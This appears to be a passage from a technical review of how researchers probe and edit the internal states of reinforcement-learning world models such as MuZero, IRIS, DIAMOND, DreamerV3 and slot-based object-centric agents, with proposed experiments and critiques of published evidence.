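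The encoded states formed a bent and stretched copy of the true grid of positions and speeds, although MuZero was never trained to reproduce either quantity. States with similar values lay close together. This suggests that MuZero may keep basic facts about the game even when its loss doesn't require them.

De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run through the latent space twice, first by encoding every real observation with $h$, then by encoding only the first observation and predicting the later states with $g$. The two paths should represent the same run, but they separated into different regions of the latent space. This happened repeatedly in other runs too. MuZero's loss doesn't keep the paths together, because $f$ can learn to produce correct outputs in both regions.

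A probe that finds the car's position in encoded states may fail on predicted ones, and a direction that moves the car at the root may have a different effect one step later. Researchers therefore need to test probes and edits at each depth of the search tree.

The predicted states may still have held the information despite the drift. De Vries and colleagues hid the real observations from the agent except at regular intervals, so it had to rely on its predictions in between. In a single run of each version, all the MuZero agents still solved MountainCar with one real observation every ten steps. Adding a penalty for the distance between the two paths brought them closer and sped up learning in MountainCar, but had no clear benefit in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

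### Where the model's predictions hold

An edit could also fail because it leads the search to futures the model predicts badly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the model's prediction errors in CartPole, Lunar Lander (a spacecraft landing game) and Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total the real game would give.

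When the agent followed its own policy, the errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew with sequence length. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in CartPole and every sequence of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. Models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in CartPole and Lunar Lander.

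They next tested how well the model supports a search that is free to explore. They replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions and estimated values by playing random moves inside the model instead of using $f$. This search had some success in CartPole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The same kind of search worked much better in CartPole with a perfect model.

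Restoring the policy prior helped partly because it pointed the search to good moves. In CartPole, He and colleagues found that it also kept the search on action sequences for which the model's errors were smaller. MuZero can therefore plan well with a model that is accurate only near its usual play. An edit that creates a strange position, or makes an unusual move attractive, may take the search to positions where the model is less accurate.

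Search during play may also matter less than MuZero's design suggests. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested agents that searched during training but played directly from the policy prior. Their median score over eight tasks was 90.3% of full MuZero's, on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0%. Search during play made a large difference in only two tasks. One was Go on a 9 by 9 board, where the agent won 72% of games against a strong amateur-level program with search and 40% without. In most Atari-like games, an edit could therefore change the agent's move through the policy prior alone.

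### Pictures from the latent state

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) looked for objects by adding a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained agents for 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15 by 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The table gives each agent's score, the score of a similar agent trained without the decoder's loss, and the quality of the pictures decoded from familiar positions. The board-game scores are Elo ratings, with the agent without a decoder fixed at 1000.

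| Game | With decoder | Without | Decoded picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1089 | 1000 | Stones accurate |
| Gomoku | 1049 | 1000 | Stones mostly accurate |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Ball missing |
| Ms. Pacman | 4529 | 3733 | Ghosts blurry |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball blurry |

The pictures were worse for positions from early in training, which the final agents no longer encountered. They also got worse when Guei and colleagues applied $g$ repeatedly without new observations. In the board games, the stones stayed clear for a few moves but were blurred after 20, though the decoded boards still roughly followed the real game. In the Atari games, the decoded sequence stayed close to the real one for five steps, the number used in training, and departed from it after that.

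Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree in Gomoku. The decoded boards were accurate after legal moves and blurry after illegal ones, such as placing a second stone on an occupied square. Some branches continued after one player had won, but they did little harm because the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

Planning can compensate for some of the other errors because the search averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so averages over 15 or 30 predicted steps were much more accurate than single estimates. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within bounds. Guei and colleagues argue that a long enough search will still find the best move if the errors average to zero.

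That condition is strong, because if a model consistently overestimates the value of a move, averaging more estimates won't remove the error. When Guei and colleagues increased the number of simulations, the agents got stronger at Go and Gomoku, and Pong scores stayed the same. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the searches reached thousands of simulations, probably because the errors accumulated.

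### What the decoder can't settle

It is tempting to conclude that MuZero represents stones but not the Breakout ball. Neither half of that conclusion follows.

The agent and the decoder were trained together, and the decoder's loss also adjusted $h$ and $g$, which pushed them to encode the stones in the latent state. An ordinary MuZero agent might not encode the stones in the same way. The similar scores don't rule this out, because a network can carry extra information without playing differently. Hamrick and colleagues also found that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations left its performance largely unchanged.

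Recovering the stones of the current position would be weak evidence, because they are visible in the input. The boards decoded a few moves later are stronger evidence, because the dynamics function $g$ receives only the latent state and the next move, so it must have added the new stones itself. This shows that $g$ can learn to update a board, at least when the training objective requires one.

The ball is more likely missing because the decoder failed to draw it. MuZero computes its policy and values only from latent states, and it gets information about the current screen only through the root state. In the tests by Schrittwieser and colleagues, random play scored about 2 points in Breakout and human testers averaged about 30. An agent can hardly score 359 without information about the ball, so the latent state must contain at least something like where the ball will come down. The decoder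 could leave the ball out with little increase in its error, since the ball covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels.

A comparison by Guei and colleagues supports this reading. They trained more Breakout agents with different weights on the decoder's loss. At the two lowest weights, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong, yet the agents scored between 351 and 384. Higher weights gave much better pictures but not higher scores. A poor picture is therefore little evidence that the agent lacks the information it needs.

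A cleaner test would be to train MuZero with its original loss, freeze its weights, and then train a probe to predict the ball's position. The probe could not change the agent, and its score would depend only on the ball, not the whole screen. Even if the probe succeeded, the ball might share a variable with the paddle, as in the simplified Pong, instead of having its own.

### An edit followed by a new search

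No published study seems to have edited one object in the latent state of a MuZero-type model and then rerun the search. Zhang came close by shifting activations along probe directions in two Atari world models, but neither is that type of model. The experiment would be feasible in Gomoku, where the input shows only the current position, so no earlier boards would contradict the edit.

Suppose it is black's turn and one row of the board looks like this. Neither player has any other immediate threat, and one white stone is in a distant corner.

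| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real board | white | empty | black | black | black | empty | empty |
| Edited board | white | white | black | black | black | empty | empty |

On the real board, black wins by playing on 6. That makes four in a row, which black can extend to five on either 2 or 7, and white can block only one. The edit would move the white stone from the corner to 2. Black's move on 6 would then threaten only 7, which white could block. The number of stones stays the same, so the edited board is an ordinary position.

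The researcher would train MuZero without a decoder, freeze it, and fit probes for the owner of each square. They would then use the probes to change $s^0$ so that 2 reads as white and the corner as empty, without changing the readings for the other squares. MuZero scales every latent state to run from 0 to 1, so the edited state would need the same scaling. The list of legal moves at the root would also have to match the new board. The search would then run without further edits, so any change deeper in the tree would have to pass through $g$.

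If the stone is an editable variable that guides planning, the tree should change in specific places:

| Part of the tree | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Value after black plays 6 | Close to a certain win | Much lower |
| White's reply on 7 | Loses to black's move on 2 | Stops the threat and attracts most of the search |
| Black's first move | Nearly always 6 | Other moves get a larger share |
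| Squares outside the edit | Normal readings | The same readings |

The best control would be to show MuZero the altered board and run an ordinary search. The edit should reproduce the resulting tree. If the ordinary search also misjudges the position, the fault is in the model rather than the edit, and the findings of He and colleagues suggest this is a real risk. A random change of the same size as the edit should not produce that tree, and moving the corner stone to another harmless square should barely affect the search.

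Another control would separate the edit's effect on planning from its effect on the policy prior. The edit changes both the prior at the root and the predicted futures, so black might abandon 6 before the search has examined anything. The researcher could keep the original prior at the root and let the edit change only the predicted states. If the search still rejects 6, and does so because white's reply on 7 now works, then the stone's variable has guided the planning. Running the search with the edited prior and the original latent state would measure the prior's effect alone.

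A failed edit would be harder to interpret. The stone might have no separate variable, the probe might have missed a second copy, or the edit might fade after one application of $g$ because predicted states use a different code. Probes at each depth could help distinguish these cases. Choosing what to edit would be easier in a system like the one in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026), where a MuZero-style search runs on states with a separate vector for each object.

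## Atari world models: the ball, the paddle and the score

MuZero searches its world model before every move. IRIS, DIAMOND and DreamerV3, three other agents that learn to play Atari games, use theirs to generate practice games instead. Each agent plays the real game for a while and stores the frames, trains its world model to predict them, trains its policy (the network that picks the moves) on the practice games, and then repeats the cycle. In the real game, the policy picks each move without a search. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents Dyna-style, after an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed in 1990.

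The world models predict different things:

- *IRIS* predicts tokens. A tokeniser turns each 64-by-64-pixel frame into a 4 by 4 grid of tokens from a codebook of 512. A transformer then predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and actions, much as a language model predicts words.
- *DIAMOND* predicts pixels. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in a few steps, guided by the last four frames and the actions, until a new frame remains.
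- *DreamerV3* predicts latent states. Each state combines a recurrent vector, which carries memory from step to step, with a set of discrete variables for the current frame. A decoder turns the state back into a picture.

DreamerV3's policy takes the world model's latent state as input, so the agent runs part of the world model during real play to compute that state from the screen. DIAMOND's policy takes only images as input, so moving the ball inside its world model during a real game would not change the agent's move. The ball variable can affect this agent only through training. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to edit the ball in the generated games, train a policy on them and check whether the policy plays differently in the way the edit implies. Nobody seems to have tried this, and most of the evidence concerns whether these models represent the ball at all.

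### Labels from the console's memory

Probing for the ball requires knowing its true position in thousands of frames. The Atari console has only 128 bytes of memory, and each game keeps its important variables there. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented source code to work out which bytes hold which variables in 22 games. Pong has six labels: the ball's column and row, the heights of the two paddles, and the two scores. Breakout has 35, most of which record whether a particular brick is still there.

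Anand and colleagues used the labels to compare methods of training a network on unlabeled Atari frames. Their linear probes predicted which of a byte's 256 possible values was correct. The table gives the average $F_1$ scores over all the games.

| Network | Small objects, such as balls | Player's object | Scores, clocks and lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Trained to predict the next frame | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
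| Trained to match patches of consecutive frames | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The network that predicts frames did worst on small objects. Anand and colleagues suggest this is because its training loss covers every pixel, so errors in the few pixels of a ball barely raise it. The decoder for MuZero probably left out the Breakout ball for the same reason. DIAMOND also learns by predicting pictures, and IRIS and DreamerV3 learn partly by reconstructing them, so the ball is a harder test for these models than the paddle or the score.

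### Reading the ball from IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang used these labels to probe IRIS and DIAMOND on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. The probes' score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}} .$$

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores about 0, and a worse one scores below 0. These are the results for the best layer in Breakout.

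| Probe | Ball's column | Ball's row | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network, linear | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle and the score can be read just as well from the raw pixels as from the models, so only the ball could show that the models have learned something.

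Even with an $R^2$ of 0.85, the probe's typical error is $\sqrt{1 - 0.85} = 0.39$ times the ball's typical distance from its average column. For the row, this ratio is about 0.65. Nonlinear probes hardly improve on this, so the row doesn't seem to be stored in a slightly more complicated code. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position much better, with scores of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang attributes this to Pong's simpler screen, which has no bricks and fewer objects.

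The ball's scores are far above both baselines, but the baselines are odd. A probe that ignored its input would score about 0. A score of −1.31 therefore means that the probe learned patterns in its training frames that didn't hold in other frames, as often happens with many inputs and few examples. A colour frame of this size has 12,288 values, more than the number of frames Zhang used, so the probe on raw pixels may have failed more because it had too little data than because the ball is hard to find. The untrained network failed even on the paddle, although random weights usually preserve such information. In tests by Anand and colleagues, probes on an untrained network located the player's object much better than guessing did (0.31 against 0.12). The ball's column in Breakout can still be considered located by the usual comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than for the squares in Othello-GPT,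 and the row is only partly readable.

In IRIS, the tokeniser's activations already give 0.83 for the ball's column, and the transformer's best layer raises this only to 0.85. The tokeniser handles one frame at a time and predicts nothing. The transformer receives the ball's position as part of its input, so finding the position in its activations shows little about what it has learned. To predict the next frame, the transformer must also compute which way the ball is moving, so probes for the ball's velocity, or for its position in a future frame, would be more informative. Zhang acknowledges that probes for a single frame may miss what the transformer computes over time.

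DIAMOND's scores change more from layer to layer. Its network, a U-Net, shrinks the picture in stages to a narrow middle layer (the bottleneck) and then expands it again. In Breakout, the linear score for the ball's column is negative in the early stages, peaks at 0.81 in the bottleneck and falls again as the picture expands. In one later stage, the linear score is −0.27 but a nonlinear probe scores 0.91. The later stages also receive detailed image information through shortcuts that skip the bottleneck, which may be why a linear probe no longer works. In Pong, the same stage has a linear score of 0.95, so the best layer for finding the ball depends on the game, even within one design.

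### An edit that changes the prediction

Zhang also edited IRIS as it played Breakout. The edit moves the activations at the transformer's fifth layer a distance $\alpha$ along the direction of the probe's weights. Zhang measured how much this changed the predicted probabilities for the next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Larger edits changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97 between edit size and divergence for the ball's column, the ball's row and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions when it makes predictions.

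But almost any direction would produce that correlation. The divergence is zero without an edit and can never be negative, so for small edits it grows roughly as the square of their size:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\alpha) \approx c\,\alpha^2 ,$$

where $c$ depends on the direction. If the sizes are spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15/16}$, or 0.97, whatever the value of $c$. A random vector with no connection to the ball could therefore give the same figure. Zhang reports no test with random directions, which would show whether $c$ is unusually large for the ball.

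The changes were also tiny. With $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. For two tokens that were equally likely before the edit, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a shift to about 53% and 47%, and 0.033 to about 63% and 37%. Zhang takes the difference to mean that the model relies more on the paddle than on the ball. However, edits of the same length can change the two probes' readings by very different amounts, so the paddle edit might correspond to a move of many columns and the ball edit to a move of less than one.

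Most importantly, the divergence doesn't show what changed in the picture. The ball might have moved left, moved right, blurred or stayed put while a brick changed colour. Zhang didn't check whether the ball appeared where the edit was supposed to put it.

A convincing test would edit IRIS's activations so that the probe reads a chosen column for the ball. IRIS would then predict the next frame, and its decoder would draw it. If the ball moves from one cell of the 4 by 4 grid to another, at least two tokens should change, one for the cell it left and one for the cell it entered. The paddle, the score and the bricks should stay the same. An edit in the opposite direction should move the ball the other way, and a random vector of the same length should not move it. The researcher could also write the new column into the console's memory, run the real game for one frame and compare the result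 with the decoder's picture.

Brodjian and colleagues scored edits this way in their simpler world of two moving discs. Looking only at the parts of the view that the edit should change, they measured the prediction's distance from the view before the edit, $d_{\text{old}}$, and from the view the simulator draws after it, $d_{\text{new}}$. The score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}} ,$$

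which is −1 if nothing changed and +1 if the edit worked perfectly. The best edit with a linear probe scored −0.10. They then trained a network to turn the discs' positions directly into activations, and overwrote a layer with its output. This scored +0.59, apparently because it wrote a rough drawing of the next view rather than an abstract position. So if a probe-based edit of the Breakout ball failed, another method might still succeed, though it might be painting the ball rather than setting a variable for it.

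### Games in which the ball disappears

Zhang probed the models on frames from the real game, but the policy learns from frames or states that the model generates. A ball that is readable when the model processes real frames may be missing from what it generates. Lu and colleagues studied generated games of Pong. They trained DreamerV3, DIAMOND and three similar agents (TWISTER, Simulus and STORM), then froze each world model and ran it with the same outside policy, trained on the real game.

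All five models made visible mistakes. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's version, and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER's version, the ball and paddle interacted in impossible ways. Simulus reversed the ball's direction in mid-flight, and STORM stopped responding to the player's actions. These are examples from individual runs, and several models made the same kinds of mistake. When the agents' own policies controlled the games, the generated frames looked consistent.

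Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in Breakout when choosing games for testing edits in *RolloutFaith*. They ran a ball detector on eight predicted frames after each starting point. It found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. STORM's training had been interrupted, and a detector can miss a blurred ball, so these figures don't measure what the designs can do. But an edit to the ball can't be scored if the ball isn't visible in the unedited frames, so the researchers replaced Breakout with CoinRun.

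Lu and colleagues next tested how useful the frozen models are for training. They discarded each agent's policy and used the agent's usual method to train a new one entirely inside the frozen model. The new policy then played the real game, where the result ranges from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
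| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each result comes from one training run and 20 games, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. In a standard set of 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in 23 with DreamerV3, 22 with TWISTER, 22 with Simulus and all 26 with STORM. Testing DIAMOND on the full set would have taken too much compute.

One explanation is that the original policies could be trained without a model that was accurate everywhere. While an agent trains, it keeps collecting real games and using them to correct its model, so the model only has to be accurate for play similar to the current policy's. Jinke He and colleagues found something similar in MuZero, whose predictions were best for the actions it was likely to take. A new policy begins with bad moves, and because the model is frozen, its mistakes about what follows them are never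 corrected.

Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the world model partway through ordinary training and letting everything else continue. DreamerV3's final score in Pong fell from 1.0 to between −19 and −21, and DIAMOND's fell from 20.8 to between 11 and 16. But Simulus did slightly better with a frozen model, and STORM's results rose and fell with no clear pattern. The need for constant correction is probably only part of the explanation.

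A bad policy also doesn't prove that the model is bad, since the training method may be the cause. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* reports on an agent that had lost a skill. Reinforcement learning inside its frozen world model did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, but imitating good examples of the model's own imagined play restored it in all three. In Pong, however, the vanishing balls are independent evidence that the models are at fault.

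### Giving the ball more weight

If the models lose the ball because it is small, making it count for more in training should help. Lu and colleagues used an image-segmentation program to mark the ball's pixels in the stored frames, then added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_p m_p (x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2}{\sum_p m_p} + L_{\text{other}} .$$

Here $x_p$ is the true value of pixel $p$, $\hat{x}_p$ is the model's value, and $m_p$ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. The new term averages the error over only the ball's pixels, so it doesn't depend on the ball's size.

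Suppose the ball covers 4 of the frame's 4,096 pixels and a model leaves it out, with an error of 1 on each of those pixels. If the ordinary image loss is an average over the frame, the missing ball adds $4/4096$, or about 0.001. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new term adds another 0.1, so leaving out the ball increases the total loss by about a hundred times as much as it would under the image loss alone.

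To test this, they trained each world model with and without the extra term on the same 100,000 steps of stored play, then trained new policies on the frozen models' pictures. The table gives the average results in real Pong over three training runs of each world model.

| World model | Without extra weight | With extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
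| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The generated games also improved in DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. In DreamerV3's games, the ball now stayed visible and bounced off the paddle. STORM's main fault was its poor response to actions, which a better picture of the ball doesn't fix. Simulus has a separate tokeniser, as IRIS does, and the extra term applied only to that tokeniser. Its policies improved, but its generated games didn't clearly improve, perhaps because the part that predicts the ball's movement was no better than before.

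The gains depend heavily on $\lambda$. DIAMOND scored −1.0 with $\lambda = 0.01$, but −18.7 with 0.1 and −20.8 with 1. Lu and colleagues tried these three values for every model and kept the one with the best results in real Pong, which makes the gains in the table somewhat larger than they would be with a value fixed in advance. When they repeated the experiment with stored play from another agent, the same four models again improved with some value of $\lambda$, but often a different value from before. The results support the idea that these models learn too little about the ball, but they don't show that extra weight reliably fixes this.

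### What a strong agent says about its model

STORM's original policy reads latent states and beat its Pong opponent easily, so the states computed from real frames must contain some information about the ball, as with MuZero in Breakout. But the model may still lose the ball after several steps of prediction, or get its movement and bounces wrong. DIAMOND's strong play is even less informative about its world model, because the policy can find the ball on the screen. Probing and editing the states or frames that the model generates is therefore necessary even when the score is good.

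A variable can also be readable at the start of a rollout and then change wrongly. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested three world models of a simulated running cheetah. Probes could read its torso speed from real states with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. Vakalis then changed the cheetah's actions and compared the actual effect on its speed five steps later with the effect each model predicted. The predictions were less accurate than assuming no effect. The models' activations changed in roughly the right direction overall, but the part of the change that encoded speed was almost unrelated to the true effect and about twice as large as it should have been. Models of another design did better on the same task.

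Checking how well a model predicts rewards may not reveal the problem. Vakalis compared five versions of another model for the same task and found that the largest version predicted rewards about as well as any, but it was the worst at predicting the cheetah's movements, and planning with it worked badly. In Pong, the equivalent would be a model that correctly predicts when a point is scored but not where the ball goes between points.

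### Other edits, and worlds with an engine

Work on editing DreamerV3 has so far aimed at its behaviour more than at individual objects. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) looked for the parts of the network that store and act on memories. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters were enough to keep the agent's full performance, and edits based on these circuits changed its behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is much better control than anyone has shown over the ball in an Atari world model, but controlling the agent's behaviour doesn't show that the network has a variable for an object's position that a researcher can set.

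Yao and colleagues came closer to editing the contents of a predicted frame. They tested ten methods, including two based on probes, for correcting mistakes in the predictions of DIAMOND, STORM and DreamerV3. In CoinRun, the best of the ten improved the accuracy of the terrain in the edited frame by 3.05 percentage points in DIAMOND, 0.71 in STORM and 0.18 in DreamerV3. Copying in activations computed from real frames improved it by 7.62, 6.17 and 1.06 points respectively. The activations can evidently carry better information than the ten methods wrote into them, whether or not a correction lasts through later predictions. The edits were also meant only to restore the true frame, which is easier than moving an object to a place the researcher chooses.

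Some developers of playable video worlds avoid the problem by keeping the objects outside the network. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) points out that a video model holds the state of its world only implicitly, in the pixels it has generated and the context it retains, so nothing keeps track of objects that leave the screen. It therefore uses an external system to store the state and apply the rules, while the video model draws the result. *Zing-1.0* (2026) similarly uses a game engine to carry out each command and a video model to render what the player sees. In such a system, changing a number in the engine moves an object, provided that the video model draws it faithfully. But the designers put that variable in the engine, so being able to edit it is no evidence that the video model has learned one of its own.

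## Object-centric models: one slot for each object

MuZero, IRIS and DreamerV3 have no set place for the ball in their latent state, so researchers who want to edit it have to search for it first. Object-centric models divide the latent state into a fixed number of vectors, called *slots*, and their training is meant to give each object its own slot. If that works, researchers can move the ball by changing one known vector.

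### Slot attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that most of these models use. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, one for each patch. The slots begin as random vectors, and a few rounds of updates bind them to different parts of the picture.

In each round, the slots compete for the patches. Let $x_i$ be the features of patch $i$ and $s_j$ the current contents of slot $j$. Three learned linear maps, $k$, $q$ and $v$, turn these into vectors of length $D$. The share of patch $i$ that goes to slot $j$ is

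$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(k(x_i)\cdot q(s_l)/\sqrt{D}\right)} .$$

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1, and one slot can gain only what the others lose. Each slot then takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i A_{ij}} .$$

Finally, as *MetaSlot* (2025) sets out, a small recurrent network combines $u_j$ with the old slot to produce the new one.

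Suppose a frame has two patches, one with the ball and one with a paddle, and the model has two slots, A and B. By chance, slot A matches the ball a little better than B does (a score of 1 against 0), and B matches the paddle better by the same amount. Slot A gets $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 0.73$ of the ball and 0.27 of the paddle, so its new contents are mostly ball, and it matches the ball better in the next round. If the scores for the ball are then 3 and 0, slot A's share of the ball rises to 0.95. The share never reaches 1, so a slot can keep a trace of an object that belongs in another slot.

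A decoder reconstructs the image, or the encoder's features, from the slots. The system is trained to reduce the reconstruction error, so it needs no object labels.

### Predicting each slot from the others

A world model also has to predict how the slots change. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, do this with two small networks, which they apply to every slot alike:

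$$\hat{s}^{\,i}_{t+1} = \text{node}\Big(s^i_t,\; a_t,\; \sum_{j \neq i} \text{edge}(s^i_t, s^j_t, a_t)\Big) .$$

The edge network computes how slot $j$ affects slot $i$. The node network combines slot $i$, the action $a_t$ and the sum of those effects. In Pong, the ball's next slot would depend on its current slot and, at a bounce, on the paddle's. The action should directly affect only the player's paddle, but the network has to learn this because the formula includes the action in every slot's update.

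Earlier models of this kind used a plain encoder, which couldn't separate objects that look alike. *Slot Structured World Models* (Collu, Majellaro and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with slot attention, which improved predictions, including those several steps ahead, in a simple world of interacting shapes.

### A Pong frame in five slots

A model with five slots might divide a Pong frame in any of these ways.

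| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good assignment | ball | left paddle | right paddle | background, scores | empty |
| One object split | ball | left paddle | top of right paddle | background, scores | bottom of right paddle |
| Two objects merged | ball and right paddle | left paddle | empty | background, scores | empty |
| Identities swapped in the next frame | left paddle | ball | right paddle | background, scores | empty |

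If the paddle is split between slot 3 and another slot, changing slot 3 would move only half of it. If one slot holds both the ball and the paddle, replacing its whole vector would move both. If the ball and the left paddle swap slots, an edit meant for the ball would change the left paddle instead.

All of these failures occur in practice. In COMET, a tree-search agent by Vakhitov and colleagues, the encoder sometimes spread the agent's body over several slots or merged a cube with the background. When objects came close together, the slots stopped matching those of earlier frames. This happened even though COMET used a common remedy for swaps, which is to start each frame's slots from the previous frame's instead of from random vectors.

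*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) describes a model that reconstructed and predicted scenes well but sometimes produced unstable policies. The suspected causes are brief disturbances in the slots when objects touch and occasional swaps of objects between slots. In Pong, the disturbances would occur when the ball bounces, which is when the ball's variable matters most.

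### Tree search over slots

Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov built ObjectZero, an agent that searches a tree of predicted slots. It is a version of EfficientZeroV2, a descendant of MuZero, that uses slots instead of a single latent state. They trained the slot encoder on pictures from random play and then froze it.

The tests of ObjectZero used two robot tasks, not games. In one, a robot finger has to touch a target before it touches any other object. ObjectZero learned this task faster than DreamerV3 and several object-centric agents, but only about as fast as EfficientZeroV2. In the other task, a robot arm lifts a block, and ObjectZero again roughly matched EfficientZeroV2 and slightly beat DreamerV3. Search evidently works over slots, but these results give no reason to prefer slots for performance.

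COMET (June 2026) uses a transformer to predict the slots and runs 50 simulations per move. Its eight tasks include one game scenario, Defend the Line, in which the player shoots approaching monsters. The paper divides each score by the best that any method reached on that task, then averages over tasks. Early in training, COMET had the highest average, ahead of UniZero (a similar search without slots) and several slot-based agents. Its lead was clearest on tasks that involve comparing simple shapes. It scored about the same as the others in Defend the Line, and a slot-based version of Dreamer did better at lifting and pushing blocks, probably because it handled badly separated slots better.

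COMET's designers call it causal because it learns a score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each slot. When the policy network chooses an action, it multiplies its attention to each slot by that slot's score. It multiplies the attention between slots $i$ and $j$ by

$$\alpha_i \alpha_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j) .$$

If the ball scored 0.9 and the background 0.1, the ball would get nine times as much weight in the decision, other things being equal. The factor between the two would be only 0.18. Vakhitov and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are learned relevance weights, not measured causal effects. The scores can also be wrong, as in Defend the Line, where part of the background got a high score.

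### Learning with slots

The weighting comes from STICA, an agent introduced in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026). Like DreamerV3, STICA learns from imagined play. Nishimoto and Matsubara, too, say that "causal" refers to dependencies between tokens, not causal inference.

On eight first-person navigation tasks, STICA's average return was 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3 and 8.39 for TWM, a transformer world model without slots. When the agent had to push an object to a goal, STICA succeeded 33.3% of the time, DreamerV3 15.6% and TWM 8.0%. But when Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of STICA on two of the navigation tasks, they found that the slots in the world model added little by themselves. The relevance weights and the policy and value networks that attend to separate slots helped more.

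Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, learn a graph of which objects are interacting. Their model, FIOC-WM, also separates each object's constant properties $c$, such as colour, from its changing ones $d$, such as position. Leaving out random noise, an object changes according to

$$d^{\,i}_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^{\,i}_t, c^{\,i}, a_t) + \sum_{j \in N_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^{\,i}_t, d^{\,j}_t, c^{\,j}) ,$$

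where $N_t(i)$ contains the objects that the graph connects to object $i$ at that moment. For the Pong ball, this set would be empty in mid-flight and contain a paddle at a bounce. The policy plans in terms of interactions. To put a kettle on a stove, for example, it first selects contact between the arm and the kettle, then between the kettle and the stove.

In a simulated kitchen with new combinations of skills, FIOC-WM succeeded 73% of the time, against 65% for the best baseline. On household tasks with new combinations of object properties, it succeeded 79% of the time, against 70%. TD-MPC2, a world-model agent without slots, did better on a simpler pushing and switching task (95% against 91%). The learned graph seems to matter, since connecting every object to every other reduced success from 81% to 63% on another set of household tasks. Feng and colleagues also compared the learned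 graph with the true interactions in a world of simple shapes, and found it more accurate than graphs derived from attention weights. This comparison tests whether the graph is correct, but not what happens when someone changes an object inside the model.

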